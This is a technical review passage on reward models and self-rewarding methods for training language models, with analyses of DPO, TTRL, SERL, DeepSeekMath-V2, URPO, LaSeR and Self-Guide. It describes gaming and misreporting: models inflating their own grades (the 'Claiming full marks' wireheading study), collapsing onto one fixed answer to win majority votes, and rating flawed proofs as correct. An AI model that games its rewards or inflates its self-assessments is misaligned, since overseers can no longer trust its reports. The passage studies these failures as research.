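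In a simplified case with one-token answers and fixed internal representations, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward never does better than chance at ranking words absent from its training data. An explicit reward can still rank those words correctly if their representations are arranged suitably. In a small experiment, they trained both kinds of reward to prefer four statements of agreement to four statements of disagreement, then paraphrased all eight. The explicit rewards ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. Chance would be 50%, so training on the original wording had reversed the implicit rewards' preference between the paraphrases.

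The results were more mixed with realistic data. Razin and colleagues used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and two training sets, one of general conversations and one of mathematics. These are the average accuracies:

| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Similar conversations | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Conversation | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
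| Conversation | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Conversation and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward was much more reliable than the implicit one when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed too, it lost its advantage, and after training on conversations the implicit reward was almost 10 percentage points more accurate. Razin and colleagues don't know why. A developer therefore can't assume that an explicit reward is safer in every unfamiliar setting. But accuracy is only one measure of a reward, and the explicit rewards also separated good answers from bad ones by wider margins. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had linked wider margins to faster reinforcement learning.

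### A reward already in the pretrained model

DPO and the implicit rewards in these tests still depend on comparison data. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim that even this data may be unnecessary, because a language model trained only to predict text already contains a general reward model.

Their argument starts from a version of inverse reinforcement learning that looks for the token values Q under which an expert's choices are most probable. Predicting the next token has the same objective, so the scores that a language model turns into probabilities are already a solution. Subtracting the value of the next state from each token's value leaves the reward for that token. When these rewards are added up over an answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving

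r(x, y) = α log π(y|x) + V(x),

where α is a scale factor and V(x) depends only on the prompt. For any one prompt, the reward thus ranks answers by how probable the model finds them.

Li and colleagues prove that these rankings approximate the true preferences, with an error of at most αHε/2 in the predicted probability of a preference. H is the length of the answer in tokens, and ε is the model's largest error in the log-probability of any token. No probability can be wrong by more than 1, so with α = 1 and answers of 500 tokens, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.004.

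The proof also assumes that the people who wrote the training text chose their words almost optimally for the true reward. This is plausible for a small set of carefully written answers, but much less so for text from the whole internet. To explain why preference training is needed, Rafailov and colleagues had pointed out that a language model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers. A reward based on probability would score that misconception highly because it is common.

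The reward also depends on how an answer is worded. Suppose the model gives a correct explanation of the bug half the time, spread evenly over ten phrasings, and a wrong stock phrase 10% of the time. Each correct phrasing has a probability of only 5%, so the wrong phrase gets a higher reward. Longer answers tend to score lower because each additional token multiplies the probability by at most 1.

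Li and colleagues report that their reward outperformed other methods of using language models as judges, and in some cases surpassed reward models trained on human preferences. They also prove that reinforcement learning on this reward can limit how errors build up over a long answer, so that the bound on the loss grows in proportion to the answer's length H instead of H². But the reward comes from the policy's own probabilities. If training includes a bonus for variety with weight α, the original policy is already optimal, so training doesn't change it. Without that bonus, training favours the answers that the model already found most probable, which helps if those answers are right but otherwise entrenches the model's mistakes.

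Razin and colleagues' theory also covers rewards obtained by showing a language model a finished answer, asking whether it is correct, and using the probability that the model replies "Yes". The formula is the same, but the model is now predicting a verdict, and an answer with unusual wording can still get a high probability of "Yes". The researchers trained judges of this kind on the same comparisons and found that their main conclusions about explicit rewards also held for these judges. Asking a model whether an answer was correct was therefore more robust to wording than measuring how likely the model was to write it, even when both rewards came from the same starting model.

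## Agents rewarded by their own judgement

A language model that can judge answers can also supply the reward for its own training, so developers need no human comparisons, correct answers or stronger model to act as judge. But every update to the policy also changes the evaluator, so the policy can get more reward by judging differently, without giving better answers.

### Three ways to compute a self-reward

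The most direct method is to have the model grade its own answers in writing. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues first used ordinary supervised training to teach a model from examples of answers and grades. The model then answered each prompt several times and scored its answers one by one. Suppose the repair agent writes four explanations of the bug and gives them 3, 4, 2 and 5 points out of five. DPO then trains the model to prefer the explanation with 5 points to the one with 2. The updated model writes and grades the next batch.

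Another source of reward is agreement among the policy's own attempts. TTRL, or test-time reinforcement learning (2025), has the policy attempt each problem several times and treats the most common final answer as correct. Attempts that give this answer earn 1 and the others earn 0. Suppose the agent has to predict what the repaired program will return for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The right answer is 2.5, but the broken program returns 3. If five of eight attempts give 3 and three give 2.5, the wrong attempts earn the reward. With the group average of 0.625 as the baseline, each wrong attempt has an advantage of +0.375 and each right one −0.625, so training makes the mistake more common. If most attempts had given 2.5, training would have made the right answer more common. Voting also needs short final answers that a program can compare, so it can't reward an explanation.

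The third source is the model's confidence. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which uses a measure called self-certainty as its only reward. For an answer of T tokens, self-certainty is

(1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ πₜ),

where πₜ is the policy's distribution over the next token at step t and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, an even distribution scores 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 0.43, and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.08. The score at each step depends on how concentrated the distribution is, whichever token the policy then picks. Other methods reward the probability of the whole answer, or low entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty, at each token.

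### Early gains

In mathematics, self-reward can at first work almost as well as training on correct answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by majority vote over 32 attempts per problem and tested it on competitions outside the training data. On two of three training sets, its best accuracy roughly matched that of a model trained on correct answers. On the third, a difficult set called DAPO, it reached about 75% of that model's final accuracy. At its peak, the self-trained model was roughly twice as accurate as before training. Zhao and colleagues report that Intuitor also matched training on correct answers in mathematics and transferred better to writing code.

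Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, compared several rewards by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on DAPO. These are its average results on six mathematics tests:

| Reward | Accuracy of a single attempt | At least one of eight attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
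| Intuitor | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Written verdicts from a language model | 13.4% | 22.5% |

Majority voting and Intuitor made single attempts more accurate but reduced the chance that at least one of eight attempts would be right. Training on correct answers did not reduce that chance. The self-trained policies apparently gave their most common answers more often and stopped producing some correct answers that had previously appeared only occasionally. Intuitor also fell about five percentage points short of training on correct answers here, so the match that Zhao and colleagues report may depend on the model and the data.

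Open-ended tasks have no final answers to count, so *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model compare its own answers. For each prompt, the model writes four answers, which make six pairs, and judges each pair four times. Half the judgements reverse the order of the two answers, because language models sometimes favour an answer for its position. An answer's reward is the share of all 24 judgements that it wins. Language models also tend to prefer longer answers, so a win counts only if the two lengths are within about 20% of each other. If the winner is 10% longer than the loser, it counts as 1/1.1, or 0.91, of a win.

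The model also receives rewards for its judgements. A judgement scores +1 if the answer it prefers has the higher overall reward, −1 if that answer has the lower, and 0 if the two are equal. After a few dozen training steps, the model's length-corrected win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. The written-grade method from 2024 reached only 51.3%, but Ou and colleagues had left out its supervised first stage to keep the comparison free of outside signals.

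The reward for judging measures only consistency. A judge that always preferred the more confident-sounding answer would earn +1 every time, and SERL has no outside verifier to correct it. The benchmark result suggests the model's judgement was good enough to guide a run of a few dozen steps, but that is too short to show whether it would stay good enough in a long one.

### A proof about confidence

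*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for these gains. The analysis uses a simplified self-reward, the logarithm of an answer's probability. In each round, the current model writes n pairs of answers, and a loss similar to DPO's trains the next model to favour the more probable answer in each pair while staying close to the current model.

According to the formula behind DPO, the ideal next model raises each answer's current probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. With β = 1, this squares the probabilities. If three answers start at 50%, 30% and 20%, the most likely answer rises to 66% after one round, 87% after two and 98% after three.

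The main theorem concerns prompts on which the final model still lacks confidence, meaning that its favourite answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds, the share of such prompts is very likely to be at most

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)],

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives to its favourite answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up. The starting model's uncertainty is κ₀, the average of 1 divided by the favourite's probability. If the favourite always has a probability of 20%, κ₀ is 5.

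Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round of self-reward can fail on hard cases when κ₀ is large compared with n. The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with further rounds, and they interpret this as repeated self-reward overcoming a weak start.

The theorem assumes that the network can represent the ideal policy and that c and γ stay above zero throughout. The assumption about c weakens the conclusion considerably. Because c covers the starting model too, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The term for a weak start is therefore never larger than the term beside it, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. c is also extremely small for long answers. If each token in a model's most likely 500-token answer has a probability of at most 90%, c is at most about 10⁻²³, and each round would need roughly 10²³ examples for the bound to be informative.

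Even with enough examples, the theorem would guarantee only that the model becomes confident. If the right answer in the example had been the one that started at 30%, it would have fallen to about 2% in the same three rounds.

### Why longer training reverses the gains

When Shafayat and colleagues continued training on DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. At the same time, the self-reward jumped and the policy moved far from the starting model. It had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. This maximizes a majority-vote reward, because every attempt gives the same answer.

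He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with five different self-rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of attempts. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

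The rewards failed in different ways. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, which favours brevity, the policy wrote very short answers. When the reward was an average over tokens, based on log-probability or entropy, the policy repeated itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

He and colleagues attribute the pattern to sharpening, in which training strengthens whatever the model already prefers. For majority voting, they prove that the policy ends up giving only the answer that was most common at the start, if that answer stays the majority and every update makes it more probable. One fully optimised round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, one round would raise the probability of the wrong answer in the repair example, which had five votes out of eight, from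 62.5% to 82%. They derive similar results for the confidence rewards.

They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using its confidence as the reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, whether it was right or wrong. On the other three, training corrected two wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one.

Sharpening alone doesn't explain the collapse, though. If the majority answers never changed, the policy would end up about as accurate on its training problems as its initial majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a single attempt. So the majority answers must change. This can happen because training on each problem updates the same weights, so a habit rewarded on some problems can spread to others.

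Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, Shafayat and colleagues took the majority votes from the starting model and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the best results from votes that changed during training. The fixed votes had all the starting model's mistakes and no additional knowledge, but the policy could no longer influence them. They also avoid a weakness of frozen reward models, which may overrate unfamiliar text, because attempts are rewarded only if they match the stored answer.

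In the second experiment, He and colleagues varied the number of training problems while keeping the number of steps at 600. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems, about half as much as with 512. A small set may let the model settle on an answer to each problem without changing much else. Developers can use this by training a model on the unlabelled problems they want it to solve. Such training on 40 problems from a mathematics competition improved accuracy without a collapse.

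Another test used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, every majority answer was wrong, yet accuracy on two other sets of problems had improved. Early gains from self-reward are therefore weak evidence that the reward identifies correct answers. He et al. cite earlier research suggesting that much of the early improvement comes from learning the expected output format.

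How long a model lasts before it collapses may help predict how much it would gain from ordinary training on correct answers. Across seven models, those that lasted longest under majority voting tended to gain most from that training. He and colleagues present this as an efficient test that needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the self-rewards are accurate, which can't be measured without correct answers.

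Tan and colleagues' written verdicts failed on competition mathematics, where checking a solution without knowing the answer can be nearly as hard as solving the problem. Written verdicts did better on the puzzle Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target and checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. In experiments by He and colleagues, the policy judged its own Countdown solutions. Its verdicts became less accurate after about 200 training steps, then recovered, while its true success rate kept rising. The success rate of a model already trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to over 80%. The version without that training improved with only one of two judging prompts.

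### Measuring the loop

Tan and colleagues describe the failure as a self-confirming loop, in which a confident mistake earns a high reward and the reward makes the model more confident in it. They measure three properties of the reward. We can illustrate these with the earlier problem, on which five of eight attempts wrongly answered 3, and a second problem, on which five attempts were right and three were wrong.

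- **Noise** is the average difference between the reward an attempt received and the reward it deserved. Majority voting gets every reward wrong on the first problem, for a noise of 1, and every reward right on the second, for a noise of 0.
- **Coupling** is 1 minus the average difference between the reward used in training and the reward that the policy's own attempts would give. When a policy votes on its own answers, these are identical, so coupling is always 1.
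- **Skew** shows whether the errors favour wrong answers. Over both problems, three right attempts got too little and five wrong ones got too much, a ratio of 0.6. Eight attempts were right and eight were wrong, so errors unrelated to correctness would give a ratio of 1. The skew is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and a negative value means too much reward for wrong answers.

A softer reward scores each attempt by the share of attempts that agree with it. In the example, its noise is 0.625 on the first problem and 0.375 on the second. It does less damage than a strict vote when the majority is wrong, but gives a weaker signal when the majority is right. In Tan and colleagues' tests, it reached 27.1% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for the strict vote.

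To study the three properties separately, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems with known answers and deliberately corrupted the rewards. More noise slowed learning and eventually made training collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Stronger coupling improved results when the majority was right and worsened them when it was wrong. In ordinary self-reward runs, the noise grew during training and increasingly favoured wrong answers.

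### Claiming full marks

A policy rewarded by its own written grade can increase its reward just by writing a higher number, whereas under majority voting it has to change its answers. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined this possibility with a proof and an experiment.

The proof considers an agent whose reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. In every state, the agent can take an action that guarantees a measured reward of 1, such as awarding itself full marks. Honest work has an expected reward of at most r, which is less than 1. With a discount rate of γ, an agent that always claims full marks has a return of

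1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

If the agent instead does one step of honest work and then behaves optimally, its return is at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Always claiming full marks therefore returns at least 1 − r more. For example, if r is 0.7 and γ is 0.9, always claiming full marks returns 10, while one honest step followed by such claims returns at most 9.7.

The advantage doesn't depend on the discount rate, and it is larger for tasks on which honest work earns less. However, the lemma describes the best policy for the measured reward, and training may not find that policy. The lemma also doesn't imply that the agent will do bad work. A model can write a good summary and still give it full marks, but the quality of the summary no longer affects the reward.

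The same reasoning applies to majority voting, where giving one fixed answer to every problem always earns a reward of 1. It doesn't apply directly to SERL's rewards for answers, because one answer can win a comparison only if another loses.

For the experiment, Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise a news article in one sentence. Each run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

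| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside score |
| Honest | Yes | Outside score; the grade is ignored |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade determines the reward. The outside score is correctness for reviews and arithmetic. For the news articles, it is ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary.

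Summarisation had the clearest results. Under Selfgrade, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while the outside score for its summaries stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average outside score. Inflation was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so making the grade count towards the reward added about 0.37.

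Inflation was smaller on tasks with clear answers. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 under Selfgrade. In the Honest condition, it was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic. Under Selfgrade, Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the arithmetic problems right, which fits the point that a model can claim full marks and also do the task.

The inflation figures for summaries are hard to interpret, because even accurate summaries score low on ROUGE when they use different words from the reference. A model that honestly rated a decent summary 0.7 would show inflation of 0.5 if the summary's ROUGE score was 0.2. SERL's results also show that this kind of score can be a poor measure of quality. In 99% of comparisons, GPT-4o preferred SERL's summaries to those of a policy trained to raise its ROUGE-L score, though that policy's summaries were only about a fifth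 as long.

The gap between scores of 0.20 and 0.05 is stronger evidence of harm, because both are on the same scale. The cause may be that each training update reinforced the summary and the grade together, so any summary that happened to come before a high grade became more likely, however bad it was.

These models were fairly small, and inflating a grade is a very simple form of manipulation. Larger models might resist it, or they might find subtler ways to influence a measurement. Africa and Ting also warn that disconnecting grades from the reward may not stop a model that understands its situation from inflating them, since it could still do so to influence whether its developers deploy it.

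### Leniency and second opinions

The Honest condition also shows that a model can overrate its work when its grade earns no reward. It doesn't show whether the model favours its own work. The model might overrate anyone's summaries equally, or it might have self-preference, a tendency to rate its own writing above equally good writing from others. It might also have self-attribution bias, a tendency to grade work more leniently when the context presents it as the model's own. Researchers could test for self-preference by having the model grade other authors' summaries of equal quality, and for self-attribution bias by having it grade the same summary twice, presented once as its own earlier output and once as someone else's. Africa and Ting's three conditions include neither comparison.

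When a model compares several of its own answers, the harm comes from biases that favour some of those answers over others, such as a preference for familiar phrasing or a mistake the model makes both when writing and when judging. Hiding who wrote an answer wouldn't remove these biases. A general bias towards its own work would matter little, because the baseline removes anything added equally to every score.

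A different model can help if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues' remedy, RLER, trains two policies on different problems and pools their attempts to decide the reward. It gives more weight to a strict vote when the policies are confident and to a softer score when they aren't. It also limits how much each policy learns from doubtful majorities, and at the end it merges the two policies into one model.

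RLER was 37.5% accurate on the six mathematics tests, compared with 35.3% for the best other self-reward method and 38.9% for training on correct answers. At least one of eight attempts was correct 52.8% of the time, down slightly from 54.8% before training. Coupling remained close to 1 when the majority was right and fell considerably when the majority was wrong. Removing the second policy hurt results more than removing any other component.

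*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, August 2026) separates the reward from the policy more completely. It trains two or more models that share no weights, and each model's reward depends on whether its answers match the majority vote of another. If the repair agent's answer is usually 3 but a second model's is usually 2.5, the agent is now rewarded for answering 2.5.

Yang and colleagues compare self-reward with a two-model arrangement in a simplified case with one right and one wrong answer. Under self-reward, a model that is right less than half the time becomes steadily less accurate, because its majority answer is usually wrong. With two models, whether a model's accuracy rises or falls depends on whether the other model's majority answer is right.

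In experiments, TTRL eventually collapsed while Co-RL remained stable. Co-RL improved the starting models by 3.0% to 7.9% on average across seven benchmarks, and it beat the strongest other method that trains without correct answers by 0.8% to 2.0%. Before training, partners from different model families shared fewer mistakes than partners from the same family. During training, same-family partners soon agreed on most problems, while partners from different families continued to disagree on more of them and were more accurate for most of the run.

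The second model's vote is still a guess, so when both models make the same mistake, each rewards the other for it. When only one model is right, the other is rewarded for switching to the right answer, but the model that was right is rewarded for switching to the wrong one.

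## One model trained as both author and judge

Co-RL keeps its models separate but gives them no outside check. Other developers have used one model to both write and judge answers, but trained its judgement against expert scores, preference data or an answer checker. If the model's verdicts earn reward only when they match an outside standard, it can't gain simply by giving its own answers top scores.

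### Marking proofs

A program can check a final number, but bad reasoning can produce the right number, and many mathematical problems require a proof instead of a number. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a language model both to write proofs in ordinary language and to find faults in them.

They trained the verifier first. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an existing model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scored 0. The verifier receives a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds, and gives a score s′. If the mathematician's score is s, the verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|.

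A verifier can earn this reward in full for the wrong reasons. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its third step divides by zero. A verifier that misses this but objects to a correct fifth step also gives 0 and earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's written analyses, and used those scores to train a meta-verifier that checks whether the verifier's objections are real and justify its score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the quality ratings, so over-optimisation may account for some of the rise.

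Next they trained a proof generator, with the verifier's score as its reward. It could improve a proof in response to outside criticism. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, though, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made accurate self-assessment part of the reward:

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m.

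Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and m is the meta-verification rating of its written self-assessment. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. These are some possible rewards:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Rating of the self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | Any | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
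| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | Any | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A generator with a fatally flawed proof thus earns 0.24 if it reports the flaw and nothing if it rates the proof perfect. Writing bad proofs because they are easy to assess doesn't help it, since raising a proof's grade by one level adds 0.38, more than the 0.24 available for self-assessment. Even a perfect proof that the generator wrongly rates as fatally flawed earns more than a slightly flawed proof that it rates correctly.

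However, the reward doesn't encourage the generator to express doubt. Suppose a proof has a 70% chance of being perfect and a 30% chance of being worthless. If an accurate assessment always gets a rating of 1, the self-assessment term averages 0.7 if the generator claims full marks, at most 0.5 if it claims a score of 0.5, and 0.3 if it claims a score of 0, so it does best by claiming full marks. With the squared-error reward that Shan and colleagues used for their critic, it would have done best by reporting 0.7.

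Shao and colleagues repeated this process over several rounds. In each round, they trained the verifier, then started the generator from the verifier's weights. Before the next round, they trained one model on selected outputs to combine both skills, and that model became the new verifier. Although the final generator does both jobs, the author and the judge were separate copies during training, so the generator's updates could not change the verifier that scored it.

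As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for experts to find. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the experts. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and an analysis counted only if a majority of meta-verification checks confirmed it. The proof received the lowest score supported by enough confirmed analyses, or 1 if no analysis found a real fault. The procedure discarded unclear cases.

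Repeated readings help with flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If it has a 10% chance of detecting a flaw in one reading, it has a 99.9% chance of detecting it at least once in 64 independent readings. But if the verifier never detects a proof's flaw, the proof gets a 1, and the next verifier then learns to score it as correct. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but in those rounds the experts influenced training only through what earlier verifiers had learned.

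For competition problems, the final model began with 64 proofs of each problem and assessed each proof 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 assessments. Experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the solved problems had passed all 64 assessments, and on the others it usually identified the real gaps in its proofs. This is good evidence that one model can learn to judge its own proofs, but little evidence about whether sharing weights helps, because Shao and colleagues didn't compare the final model with a separately trained pair.

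### Sharing the weights throughout training

*URPO* (Unified Reward & Policy Optimization; Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model with GRPO and kept no separate copy of the judge at any stage. The training tasks were mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, sets of answers that people or other AI systems had already ranked, and open-ended instructions.

On the ranked sets, the model scores every answer, and its reward is the share of pairs it puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Four explanations of a bug make six pairs, so one reversed pair gives a reward of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. On open-ended instructions, the model writes eight answers and scores them together, and each answer's score becomes its reward. The update reinforces the answers but not the text that contains the scores, which removes the direct incentive for grade inflation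 that Africa and Ting studied.

For the first 100 steps, Lu and colleagues left out the open-ended instructions so that the model could learn to judge before its scores affected its answers. They compared URPO with policies that used a separate, frozen reward model trained on the same preference data. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Test | Separate model giving one number | Separate model writing out scores | URPO |
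|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 36.4 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 9.6 | 12.1 | 16.5 |
| Average of all mathematics tests | 32.1 | 32.7 | 35.7 |

The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. With Qwen3-8B, URPO followed instructions better than the stronger baseline, but the two scored almost the same in mathematics (39.6 and 39.8). Mathematics scores were also close when training started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained on example answers. Reinforcement learning on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B collapsed, so Lu and colleagues switched to a version with extra training in reasoning.

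The model also became a better judge than the reward model it replaced. It scored 85.2 on RewardBench, which tests agreement with known preferences, while the reward model scored 83.6. But this version had trained only on ranked sets and checkable problems, so it had never rewarded its own answers. The outside rankings were essential to good judgement, since a version trained without the ranked sets scored 62.4, compared with 57.2 for the untrained model.

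The version that never rewarded its own answers also averaged 35.0 in mathematics, well above either separate-judge baseline. Most of URPO's gain in mathematics therefore didn't depend on self-reward. Practice at judging may have improved the model's reasoning, as Lu and colleagues suggest. The policy may also have benefited just from training on more data, since in the baselines only the reward model learned from the preferences.

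### A verdict in one token

Written self-assessments make the model generate much more text. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LaSeR*, avoid this by reading the verdict from a single probability. They choose a token that the model has no ordinary use for and, when the model finishes a solution, calculate the probability p that this token would come next. For the Qwen models, the score is

r = 0.1 × (log p + 23).

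Before training, log p is close to −23 for every solution, so the score r is close to 0. During training, an answer checker gives each solution a mark v of 1 or 0, and an extra loss of (r − v)² moves the score towards that mark. A score of 1 requires a log p of −13, which is a probability of about two in a million. The model can therefore give a solution a score of 1 with almost no chance of writing the token, and the extra loss barely interferes with its solutions.

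LaSeR's formula is DPO's implicit reward applied to a single token, with β = 0.1. DPO has to compare two answers to cancel the term β log Z, but here the token starts out so improbable that Z is almost exactly 1 and the term is almost 0. LaSeR can therefore score a solution without comparing it with others.

Yang and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems, with and without this extra loss. They measured solving by accuracy, and judging by the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy in judging its correct solutions and its accuracy in judging its incorrect ones. A model that approves every solution therefore scores 0 on judging.

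| Starting model | Solving, GRPO | Solving, LaSeR | Judging, GRPO | Judging, LaSeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 42.7 | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 77.6 |

Judging improved far more than solving. The GRPO models gave verdicts when prompted but had no training in judging, so the comparison favors LaSeR. In a fairer test, Yang and colleagues built a separate reward model from Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B and trained it on 500,000 solutions by the LaSeR policy. It scored 78.9 on that policy's solutions, compared with 77.6 for the policy's own verdicts and 76.8 for an existing reward model with 72 billion parameters. Separate weights therefore helped slightly but required training and running a second model.

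LaSeR also uses its verdicts in the policy's reward, with a weight of 10% against 90% for the answer checker. This limits the damage from any bias in the verdicts, such as a preference for short solutions. Yang and colleagues plotted solutions to one problem, and the correlation between length and score was −0.83. Wrong solutions tend to be longer, so a judge that relies on length is often right, but the frozen critic in *Unlocking the Critic* showed what can happen when a policy trains on such a score alone.

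### A verdict before every action

*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Guide, a method in which an agent judges its own progress during a long task. Before each action, the model labels its progress as positive, neutral or negative and gives a short reason. It then chooses the action with this assessment in its context. During part of training, each label also adds 0.1, 0 or −0.1 to the reward for the whole attempt.

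The repair agent might edit the wrong function, notice that the change has no effect, and label its progress negative. It could then backtrack before submitting. The label would also lower the attempt's reward, which would help training distinguish this attempt from a failed one that came closer to success.

Self-Guide's labels have no outside check. In DeepSeekMath-V2, URPO and LaSeR, training rewards or adjusts a verdict according to how well it matches a standard. In Self-Guide, a "positive" label earns 0.1 whether or not the agent has made progress, and training reinforces the labels together with the actions. One set of household tasks allows up to 50 steps, so an agent that labelled every step positive could collect 5 points, while completing the task earns 1.

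Wang and colleagues control this risk with a schedule. For the first 40 of 100 training steps, the labels guide actions but earn no reward. Their weight rises to its full value over the next 10 steps, stays there for 20, and falls back to zero over another 10. Success in the environment alone determines the reward for the rest of the run. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gave these results on WebShop, a simulated online shop:

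| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No self-assessment | 32.0% |
| Labels guide actions only | 49.2% |
| Labels also earn reward from the start | 39.7% |
| Reward for labels phased in but not out | 53.2% |
| Reward for labels phased in and out | 56.3% |

Most of the gain came from using the assessments to choose actions. Rewarding the labels too early erased more than half of the gain. Improvements were smaller with larger models and in two other environments, but the methods ranked in the same order. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model completed 86.7% of household tasks without self-assessment, 91.4% with guidance and 96.9% with the full method.

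The judging improved as well. Wang and colleagues froze one version of the policy and gave it assessments from different stages of training. It completed 18% of tasks with assessments from step 10 and 27% with those from step 80. In another test, they trained the assessor in advance with feedback from a 32-billion-parameter model that could see how each attempt ended. Using that assessor in reinforcement learning made training unstable or produced gains that didn't last, which they attribute to a mismatch with the changing policy. Aggarwal and colleagues had also found that a judge's familiarity with a particular policy mattered.

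On WebShop, self-assessment discouraged untrained models from buying too early but didn't give them a better way to choose a product. The share of failed attempts with a premature purchase fell from 69% to 22%, but the share in which the agent kept repeating the same search rose from 18% to 68%.

### Where the judge remains separate

All four systems end up with one model in both roles, but they differ in what they keep apart during training:

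| System | Weights | What corrects the judging | What the judge receives | Can policy updates change the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Separate copies until the end | Expert scores, then automatic labels | The problem and the finished proof | Not within a round |
| URPO | Shared | Existing rankings | The instruction and all eight answers | Yes |
| LaSeR | Shared | An answer checker | The problem and the finished solution | Yes |
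| Self-Guide | Shared | Only success in the whole task | The attempt so far | Yes |

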